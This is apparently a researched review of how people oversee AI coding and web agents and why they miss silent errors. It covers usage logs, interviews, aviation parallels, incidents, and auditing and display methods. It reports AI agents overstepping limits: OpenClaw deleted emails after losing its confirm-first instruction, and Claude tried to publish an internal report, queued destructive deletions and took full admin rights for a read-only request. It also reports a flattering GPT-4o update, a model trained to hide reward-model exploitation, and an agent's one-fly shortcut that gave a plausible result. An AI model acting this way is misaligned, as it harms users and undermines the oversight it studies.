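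The larger gap for surprise-based correction is that an automatic program scored every attempt. People who react only now and then are harder to predict, so a model may gain less by trying to work out what they will notice. The results also don't show that training on people's reactions produces reward-seeking. In 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and hides that it does so, but researchers trained it to do this. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers said that the method could also measure flattery, but that they had not explored such uses much.

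The same method could test whether an agent takes advantage of what people overlook. Researchers could train one copy of a coding agent on documents that describe its users as always checking refunds but rarely checking dates, and another copy on documents that describe the reverse. If each copy made more mistakes in the area its documents described as rarely checked, selection alone could not explain the difference, because both copies would have had the same training before the documents.

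## Evidence from deployed systems: logs, interviews and incidents

Far more people use agents outside the laboratory than in it, and they use them for work that matters to them. Companies log what these users approve and interrupt, researchers ask them how they check an agent's work, and some failures become public. Unlike in a laboratory study, nobody plants the errors or tells users afterwards which ones they missed.

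### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's study of Claude Code sorted interruptions by reason and also compared new users with experienced ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share passes 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

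Anthropic's interpretation is that users change strategy as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. People seem to move from reviewing every action towards correcting the agent when it surprises them. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubles, but experienced users still let about 91 per cent of turns run without interruption, so both descriptions fit.

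The rise may have other causes. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings lead beginners to approve each action. The experienced users may also have differed from the beginners from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

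Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Mackworth's experiment suggests that someone watching a turn that long would miss more as time went on, and someone who leaves the agent alone can be surprised only by its final output.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions involve a person even when nothing has surprised them, but an agent would not ask about refunds if it had never considered them.

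### The errors missing from a log

Anthropic also tracked its own staff, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company concludes that staff were getting better results with less need to intervene.

The fall in interventions does not establish this. Suppose that every intervention corrected an error and that staff noticed 60 per cent of errors in August, which would mean nine errors per session. If they still noticed 60 per cent in December, errors had fallen to 5.5 per session. If they noticed 37 per cent, errors had stayed at nine, and if they noticed 30 per cent, errors had risen to 11. The log would look the same in all three cases, because it records only the errors that staff corrected.

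The success rate is better evidence because it doesn't depend directly on how often people stepped in. But Claude itself judged whether each session succeeded. If the code ran, the tests passed and the user moved on, a model reading the session would have little more reason than the user to suspect a silent error. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure covers every session. The agent probably did improve, but these figures don't show how much its errors fell.

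### What a 97 per cent approval rate can mean

Approval logs have the same gap. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement, reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, although it grants that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer would approve just as many if 97 per cent of the requests were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read them.

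Other figures in the announcement support Anthropic's interpretation. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had set a standing permission for some shell commands, and nearly all of these permissions were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In a controlled experiment, paid testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands the researchers planted.

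Users reject proposals much more often when the agent presents a plan, turning down 39 per cent of plans. They may read plans more carefully than individual commands, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and people can reject one because they prefer a different approach. The gap between 3 and 39 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans.

Anthropic had a model re-examine sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, to find harm that people had let through. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, where a classifier checks each action instead. This method doesn't rely on user complaints, so it can count some errors that a log of corrections would miss. However, it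 covers only the kinds of harm that the safety systems flag, which would not include a billing function that ignores refunds. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic published the comparison to support a change to its product.

That change took effect on 14 August 2026, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. An edit to the gym's billing function is none of these, so the agent can make it without asking. The developer may still review the finished code, but no longer gets a prompt when the agent makes the edit. Catching ordinary mistakes therefore depends more on someone noticing the result, although the old prompts may have caught few of them.

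### People who never step in

Coding tools record interruptions from people whose tasks differ. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people to work with an agent that operates websites. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own choice, for a total of 400 runs. Participants could pause the agent at any point, act themselves and hand control back.

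People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop, or ignored a requirement such as a maximum price. Sometimes they discovered a preference only by watching. For example, a person who had asked for toothpaste without naming a brand might object once the agent began to choose one. Reisenzein and colleagues' account of expectations formed after the event would predict this. People also took over for awkward menus or CAPTCHAs.

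The researchers described each person's habits with four measures: how often they stepped in, how many steps they took themselves, how late in the task they did so, and whether they returned control. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the participants into four groups:

| Style | When the person steps in | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | The person tends to finish the task alone |
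| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Control passes back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The person almost always hands control back |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | The agent completes the task |

With 20 people, the groups average only five members each, and the researchers choose how many groups the algorithm returns. The styles are therefore a convenient description of these participants, and a larger sample might divide differently. The differences between people still matter for training, because if an agent learns from everyone's corrections together, the tastes of people who step in often will have more influence on how it treats everyone.

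Guo and colleagues next trained models to predict when a person would step in. They left the hands-off group out of the training and test data because it had no interventions to predict. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the people whose silence is hardest to interpret. Those participants may have had nothing to correct, missed errors, or noticed errors and let them go.

Predicting interventions was hard even for the other groups. The best model was right about 85.3 per cent of steps, the same as if it had always predicted no intervention. Its F1 score, which combines the share of interventions it caught with the share of its predicted interventions that were correct, was 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Predicting an intervention at every step would have scored 0.26.

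The researchers built a version of the agent that asks for input only when it expects the user to step in. Sixteen people, most of them new to the study, rated it 36.8 per cent higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. Such an agent could save its users much effort, but it has learned when people do intervene, which may differ from when they should. If users reliably object to a wrong brand of toothpaste but overlook a recurring subscription, the agent will ask about the toothpaste and not about the subscription.

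### What developers check

Logs record what people did, but not what they looked at or why. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. All used agents for their jobs at least weekly, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

Few of them watched an agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and those who did only skimmed it. They suspected trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. The robot supervisors in *Q-OIL* seem to have relied on similar signs, since their takeovers tended to follow a lack of progress. No such sign appears when an agent quickly writes a billing function that omits refunds.

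Before the agent started, the developers also set limits on what it could delete, wrote standing instructions, broke large tasks into small ones and argued over plans with it. This kind of preparation might also explain the fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff. If people learn to give better instructions, the agent makes fewer errors without having improved, and it might do worse with someone less practised.

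The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, for which they used four shortcuts. The last column applies each one to the gym's billing function:

| What the developer relies on | What it can reveal | Why the refund bug could pass |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan, as a guide to what it did | A bad approach | The plan says to total each member's charges and doesn't mention refunds |
| Passing tests | Crashes and whatever else the tests cover | No test includes a refund |
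| A quick look at files, function names and summaries | Missing files or unnecessary functions | The function has a sensible name and is in the right place |
| Trust in the agent when the subject is unfamiliar | Very little | The developer has never worked on billing |

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these are necessary adaptations, not laziness, because agents produce more than anyone can read. One participant said they read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know how the code worked. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had also reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but reading everything protects only against errors that the reader would recognise.

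Another participant gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. This is sensible if the agents make different mistakes. But if both leave out refunds because the request didn't mention them, the participant will feel more confident in a wrong total.

The interviews also show how corrections can go unnoticed in a log. When an agent went off course, one developer found that redirecting it rarely worked, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. A company counting dissatisfied replies could miss this correction because the complaint went into a new request. Others felt they had to review all the code again after every fix, since the agent might have changed something else. That makes each correction more work and gives people a reason to let small errors go.

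Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, where they had generous budgets and tended to give agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that so few people watched the agent live because the tasks were small. The study was based on interviews about people's habits, so it could not measure how many errors each shortcut let through. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users of coding agents named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

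### The right number from the wrong fly

Fieldworkers can see errors that users would not think to mention in an interview. For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies.

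The agent produced a tidy file with figures in the range that the laboratory accepted as correct. The researchers did not discover that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group until they reviewed its method. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

Suppose five flies move at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 14, which is also the speed of the third fly, so an agent that looked only at that fly would report the correct average. If it looked only at the fifth fly, its answer would be more than a quarter too high. The correct answer would not surprise any reader, so even someone who checked the output carefully would approve the work and teach the agent a method that fails on other data.

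The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, also described a task where an agent labeled when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so on a graph, the line for one leg should rise as the line for the other falls. If the lines rose and fell together, Ryo would know at a glance that the analysis had gone wrong.

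This check works because Ryo knows how flies walk and can see when the graph looks wrong. But it misses some errors. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting will attach every label to the video one frame out. The program runs without errors, the lines still alternate and the graph still looks plausible.

The laboratory found the single-fly shortcut because its researchers were testing agents and routinely examined the agents' procedures. Ordinary users would find such checks much harder. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that was asked which presidential birthplaces in the United States are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to produce an answer of two city names. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

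### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

The interviews and fieldwork describe people at one point in time, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that people become worse supervisors the longer they do the job. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. It starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared to take over in the rare cases that still need them.

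Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents that learn from their users. A tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads fluently. The approval counts as a success in training, so the agent learns to produce more confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next supervisor has less to examine and approves even faster. In the earlier worked example, training removed the visible errors, but the chance of noticing each type of error stayed constant. Here training would lower that chance too, so errors would become both more common and harder to find.

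Some evidence supports one half of this loop. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who judged them. The other half, in which convincing output gradually weakens people's judgment, remains a conjecture for agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite findings on reduced vigilance and lost skills in other kinds of automation, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker brain connectivity. But writing an essay with a chatbot is quite different from checking a billing function, and weaker connectivity during one task doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill.

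The paper considers the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas with an agent the user must authorise actions while keeping track of a multi-step plan. This is a good reason to think that supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The rise in interruptions among experienced users of Claude Code is at least compatible with some learning.

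Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that when people disagree with an agent less and less often, they may be giving in rather than responding to better work. The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions could be an example, but the log fits their opponents' view equally well. The position paper is also not independent of the interviews and the fieldwork, because Passi is an author of all three works and the paper takes some of its evidence from the other two.

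### Automation surprise in aviation

Airline pilots have supervised automation for much longer than anyone has supervised AI agents. An aircraft's autoflight system works in modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a chosen rate. The same input can mean different things in different modes. On early Airbus A320s, dialling in "33" could command a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees or at 3,300 feet per minute, which is several times steeper at normal approach speeds. The system can also change modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude, and it shows the change with a short label on a display.

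Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) used the term "automation surprise" for situations in which something the system does, or fails to do, surprises the crew. They traced these surprises to earlier misunderstandings, which open a gap between what the crew thinks the automation is doing and what it is set up to do. The crew may discover the gap only when the aircraft starts to behave strangely. Similarly, a developer may believe that an agent is totalling net charges when it is totalling gross ones, and discover the error only when a member complains.

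A person can make such a discovery without being startled. Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A loud noise can startle someone who expected it, and an aircraft that slowly leaves its planned path can surprise its crew without startling them.

In a simulator study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour scenario. The pilots paid far more attention to basic flight information than to the labels showing what the automation was doing, and they often missed mode changes that the system made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the new label without working out what it meant for the aircraft, much as most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

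*Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots about routine flights. On average, a pilot experienced about three automation surprises a year, and these rarely had serious consequences. The aircraft ended up in an undesired state, such as a speed or altitude the crew would not have chosen, in fewer than 10 per cent of the cases examined.

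The figure of three a year includes only mismatches that a pilot noticed and remembered. Pilots could not report a mode change that nobody saw if the flight then continued normally. A company's log of corrections has the same gap. The simulator results suggest that the gap may be large, but the scenario included events chosen to be difficult, so pilots probably miss fewer changes on an ordinary flight.

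*Models of Automation surprise* (2017) used a field survey to compare two explanations of why automation surprises pilots. The first treats surprises as failures of individual thinking, judged against what the pilot should have known. The second treats them as part of how people and machines together make sense of a changing situation, and it fitted the data well. This suggests that training individual pilots to pay more attention may not be the best remedy. If the same is true of coding agents, telling the gym's developer to concentrate harder will achieve less than changing what the agent shows about refunds.

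The comparison with agents has limits. Airliners normally have two trained pilots whose job includes monitoring, and their instruments usually show a dangerous deviation during the flight. Airlines can also analyse recorded data from flights on which nobody reported a problem. Coding agents leave detailed records too, but someone will find an error in a 90-message record only if they have a reason to read it.

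### How four failures came to light

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting her emails. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue saw this happening but could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer running the agent.

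Nearly everything favoured a correction, since Yue was watching, had given an explicit instruction and cared about the result, and deleted emails are easy to see. She ran into difficulty at the last of the six steps, when she tried to intervene. But she had missed an earlier error. According to Yue's account in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the session to keep working, and in doing so it lost the instruction to ask first. Nothing on the screen showed this until the deletions began. Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where the problem did not arise, so its good record there was weak evidence of how it would behave with the real one.

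Users often liked the faulty GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and then withdrew for excessive flattery. In its account of the update, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that previously kept flattery in check. Small trials before the release suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, after users had complained publicly and shared examples.

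A person who receives one flattering answer may simply be pleased, but the fault was easier to recognise when people compared many answers or saw the model praise somebody else's bad idea. The complaints came quickly because millions of people used ChatGPT and could show each other the answers they got. A company that installs an agent for twenty employees has far fewer people to compare answers, and even millions of users might not have complained about a fault less obvious than flattery.

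An automatic check can sometimes prevent harm without a person first noticing the error. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode describes three cases from its own offices in which the classifier stopped Claude before it acted. In one, Claude had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, Claude was about to stop processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster, and had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, Claude responded to a request for read-only access to billing data by choosing a role with full administrative control. Anthropic was explaining why customers should accept the check, so its examples naturally don't include anything the check missed.

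| Failure | How it came to light | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw deletes emails | The owner saw it happen | During the deletions |
| A ChatGPT update flatters its users | Users complained and shared examples | Within days of release |
| Claude tries to publish an internal report | An automatic check blocked it | Before publication |
| An agent measures one fly instead of the group | Researchers reviewed its procedure | After the result had passed |

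### Failures that never become cases

More has to happen before outsiders learn of an incident than of a correction. Somebody has to notice the failure, recognise that the agent caused it and decide to make it public, and others have to find it interesting enough to repeat. Yue's post drew close to ten million views partly because Yue is an expert in AI safety who had lost control of an agent, whereas a bookkeeper with the same problem might have told only a colleague.

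Suppose agents delete important files 1,000 times in a year and make 1,000 silent billing errors. People notice 80 per cent of the deletions and 5 per cent of the billing errors. Of the errors they notice, they publicise one in ten deletions but only one in fifty billing errors, because billing errors make a duller story. The public record would contain 80 deletions and one billing error, although the two were equally common. These rates are invented, but any similar difference in noticing and reporting would distort the record in the same direction.

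Delays in recording incidents add to the distortion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the entry for Yue's case, dates the incident to 23 February, but the database added the entry only on 18 June. If a famous failure that its victim saw at once can take almost four months to enter a database, an error that an accountant finds at the end of the year will take much longer. Counts for recent months therefore lean towards failures that people can see immediately, and a sudden rise in spectacular incidents may be weak evidence of how often quiet ones occur.

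Accounts of a single incident can also disagree about what happened. The database records that the agent attempted to delete Yue's emails, Windows Central reports that it deleted a large part of the inbox, and a speaker whom Ahmed quotes says that it deleted everything. All three accounts are based on Yue's posts. Such a case shows that an agent may lose an instruction when it compresses its record, and developers can test for that. But reported cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody reports the sessions in which an agent lost an instruction but did nothing the user noticed.

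The same selection makes people look better at catching errors than they are. Every incident report describes a failure that somebody noticed, so a company that studied only these reports would find a detection rate of 100 per cent. The laboratory's single-fly error is unusual among these cases because the researchers found it after the result had passed. If they had reviewed only the runs that looked wrong, they would have recorded the result as a success.

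## Tests of ways to find the errors nobody noticed

A company whose agent takes a thousand actions a month can't examine them all as closely as the fly laboratory examined its agents' work, but it can examine a few at random. A random audit is as likely to include a refund bug as a crash.

### What fifty checks can tell

In the running example, 200 of the agent's 1,000 actions are wrong. An auditor who draws 50 actions at random and recognises every error will find ten on average, which gives the true rate of 20 per cent. A single audit will typically miss that rate by about 6 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50)), so about 95 per cent of audits would give an estimate between 9 and 31 per cent. Checking four times as many actions would halve the standard error, whereas collecting more of the developer's corrections wouldn't bring their estimate of 8.5 per cent any closer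 to the truth.

The developer can do somewhat better by auditing only the 915 actions that drew no reaction. If every correction was justified, the other 85 were wrong and don't need checking. Checking 50 of the 915 reduces the standard error of the overall error rate to about 4 points. An audit also lets the developer estimate p and h separately. If about a tenth of the sample has refund bugs, there are about a hundred in total, and since the developer corrected five, h is about 0.05.

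A small audit can easily miss rare errors. If the agent deletes a backup once in 1,000 actions, an audit of 50 actions has a 5 per cent chance of including the deletion. An auditor who finds no errors in those 50 can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 6 per cent.

Auditors also have to recognise an error when they see it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers recognised 45 per cent of the silent errors. An auditor who caught every crash but did no better on silent errors would, on average, report an error rate of 14.5 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent, even after checking all 1,000 actions. So the auditor needs something the developer lacked, such as the gym's written requirements and a test case for each, including a charge with an equal refund.

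### Checking some actions more often than others

Auditors often want to spend more time where errors would do the most harm. Suppose 200 of the actions involve billing, and these contain all 100 refund bugs. The auditor randomly picks one in five of the billing actions (40 actions) and one in eighty of the other 800 (10 actions). On average, the auditor will find 20 refund bugs and 1.25 crashes, so about 43 per cent of the sample will be wrong, more than double the true rate.

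To correct for this, the auditor weights each error by one divided by the chance of checking that action. A refund bug then counts as five errors and a crash as eighty, so the total is 20 × 5 + 1.25 × 80 = 200, which is correct. Because one crash more or less changes the total by 80, the standard error of the overall rate rises to between 8 and 9 points. But the estimate for refund bugs becomes far more precise than in a simple audit of 50.

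If the developer reviews only work that looks odd, normal-looking actions have no chance of entering the sample, so weighting can't correct for their absence.

The same weights can be used in training. Suppose a random twentieth of the agent's actions go to an auditor who recognises every error, and the agent loses 20 points instead of 1 for each error found. The agent then loses 1 point per error on average, however normal the error looks. If the agent in the worked example learned from these audits as well as from the developer's corrections, five rounds of training would leave fewer than 1 silent error per 1,000 actions, compared with 89 without the audits. Real training would be much less smooth, because an audit of 50 actions would contain about five silent errors in the first round and usually none by the last.

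### Two reviewers who miss the same things

Without an audit, a company might ask two people to review all 1,000 actions separately and compare the errors they found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, and both find m of the same ones, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m.

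Suppose both reviewers notice errors at the developer's rates, 80 per cent of crashes and 5 per cent of refund bugs, and neither influences the other. On average, they would find:

| | Crashes | Refund bugs | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's work | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each reviewer | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Found by both | 64 | 0.25 | 64.25 |
| Found by neither | 4 | 90.25 | 94.25 |

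The formula gives 85 × 85 / 64.25, or about 112 errors. The two lists together contain about 106 different errors, so the company would conclude that about seven remain, when the true number is 94. Each reviewer would also confirm three-quarters of what the other had found, which looks reassuring.

The method fails because it assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no easier than average for the other to find, when in fact crashes are easy for both and refund bugs are hard for both. Calculating each type separately corrects the estimate for crashes (80 × 80 / 64 = 100) but not for refund bugs. In 78 per cent of cases the reviewers would have no refund bug in common, and the formula would then divide by zero.

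AI reviewers can share blind spots too. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as office coworkers, AI judges caught 82 per cent of failures when the work failed four or more of the benchmark's checks, but only 32 per cent when it failed just one, as most failed work did. Each judge was also worse at catching its own model's failures than other models', by 24 to 33 percentage points after adjusting for the other judges' results on the same work. Two copies of one model would therefore make poor independent reviewers, especially of that model's work. A judge given the list of checks did much better and agreed with a human reviewer more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other.

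### Planting errors on purpose

Seeded errors are known errors that someone plants to see whether reviewers catch them, so they measure h directly. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed the method for software in the 1970s. Suppose a colleague plants 100 refund bugs in the agent's work, and the developer catches five of them along with five real ones. The developer seems to notice about one refund bug in twenty, so the work probably contains about 100 real ones in total.

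The calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. If the colleague plants crashes, the developer will catch 80 per cent of them, and the five real refund bugs will seem to be five out of a total of six. People can also plant only the mistakes they think of, so a colleague who never thought about refunds will not plant a refund bug.

A related method, mutation testing, evaluates a program's tests instead of its reviewers. A tool makes small changes to working code, such as turning a minus into a plus, and records whether any test fails. This would expose weak tests for a line that subtracts refunds, but the agent's function has no such line for the tool to change.

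Airports have routinely planted errors for many years. Threat image projection inserts prerecorded pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags during normal screening. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe it as a way to measure how well security officers detect threats.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* strongly recommends pooling each officer's results over many images and drawing on a large collection of threats that represent what officers are supposed to find. It also advises accounting for how hard each threat is to recognise, the angle it appears from, what lies on top of it and how cluttered the bag is. Small samples can mislead. In the gym's case, a developer who notices 5 per cent of refund bugs has a 36 per cent chance of missing all of the first 20 planted ones, and would then look the same as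 someone who never notices any. Some projected threats also fit poorly among the other items in the bag, and officers catch these more often. A planted bug in a different coding style might likewise make a reviewer seem more alert than they are.

Planted errors could also improve detection, though the case for using them this way is weaker than the case for using them to measure it. Planting makes targets less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect. It also shows people what they missed, which may have helped the programmers in the second round of the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. But planting doesn't keep people alert by itself. CASRA (2018), a Zurich research centre for airport security, describes a study that used planted threats to track officers at checkpoints and found that detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

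The two uses also interfere with each other. If planted errors make reviewers more alert, the measured h applies only while the planting continues. A company that planted errors for a week and then stopped would overestimate what its reviewers catch afterwards.

Companies have begun to do this with agents. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands planted for them, so their h for that kind of error was 0.14. Anyone who plants errors in real work has to remove the ones that reviewers miss, or the gym will send out wrong bills. They also have to keep planted errors out of the agent's training data, so that the agent isn't penalized for mistakes it didn't make.

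### Displays that show more of the work

A better display might help reviewers miss fewer errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that operates websites and lists its steps next to screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure.

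The second study compared three summaries of finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent with a cited text, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each summary, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took a similar shortcut when they relied on the agent's plan.

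For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the agent's interface and linked each item to the matching step and screenshot. Participants used both the old display and the new one to judge finished tasks, half of which the agent had done wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
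| Average confidence when they approved a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few people, the differences in accuracy and speed are compatible with no effect at all, and the evidence for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. Still, extra confidence in wrong answers is a bad result for a tool meant to catch them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks raised confidence. They had written the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. A checklist for the billing function could wrongly show a tick beside "totals each member's charges" for the same reason.

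Participants liked the list of assumptions, and two more recent designs make such a list their main feature. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, tested Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside a running agent. The panel lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified, such as the formula for how many dishes a potluck dinner needs. Sixteen people made small web applications or short videos, once with the panel and once without.

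With the panel, participants spent 13 per cent of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35 per cent without it. Six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted something else, and stepped in before it was finished. But the median rating for mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Many participants also paid more attention to the panel than to the code, which might make them more likely to miss an error that the panel doesn't list. Pu and colleagues planted no errors, so their results don't show whether people caught a larger share of errors with the panel.

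*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), the University of Washington study, did measure an effect on people's judgement. Its 48 participants, who had some knowledge of statistics, read an AI agent's answers to two questions, one of them whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Experts had already found several defensible ways to analyse the same data, with results ranging from positive to negative. For one question, each participant saw a single analysis, the one with either the highest or the lowest result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each.

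Participants stated their belief before and after, which gives a measure called the weight of advice:

weight = (final belief − first belief) / (agent's result − first belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. Participants gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight on average when they could see the alternatives. They rarely came up with specific alternatives themselves when asked what they would try next. The alternatives added about 138 seconds to each review, and participants found the task more demanding. Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three.

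Displays of this kind can give people an expectation they lacked, which highlighting and warnings don't. A panel that showed a total of $40 with refunds ignored and $0 with refunds subtracted would give an expectation to a developer who had never thought about refunds. But something has to identify the handling of refunds as a choice first. Experts supplied the choices for the path maps. Sidecar extracts them from the agent's reasoning and code, and an agent that overlooked refunds may leave no trace of a decision about them.

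The extra time also limits where such a display makes sense. At 138 extra seconds per action, it would add 38 hours to a review of 1,000 actions but less than two hours to an audit of 50.

### Help from another AI

An AI assistant could save reviewers some of this time. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was safe or a model was lying. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

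One assistant, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. The other, based on Google's Gemini, split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers also had each model answer the questions alone, to see how often people were right where the model was wrong.

| Assistant | People's overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
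|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed because a gain and a loss nearly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the 65.3 per cent of questions that Sonnet alone got right, which added 4.8 points to the total, and fell by 16.1 points on the rest, which took away 5.6. The loss matters more for oversight, because the reason to ask people is that they can correct the model's mistakes, and they add nothing by agreeing with it when it is right. On detailed but unsafe plans for an agent, accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with the first assistant and to 84.9 per cent with the second.

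Offering alternatives did not prevent this. In one set of questions about deception, the list sometimes included the right answer when Sonnet preferred a wrong one. In those cases, only 11 per cent of the people who picked a listed answer picked the right one, even though the screen didn't show which one Sonnet preferred. The Gemini assistant was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about culture it answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions itself.

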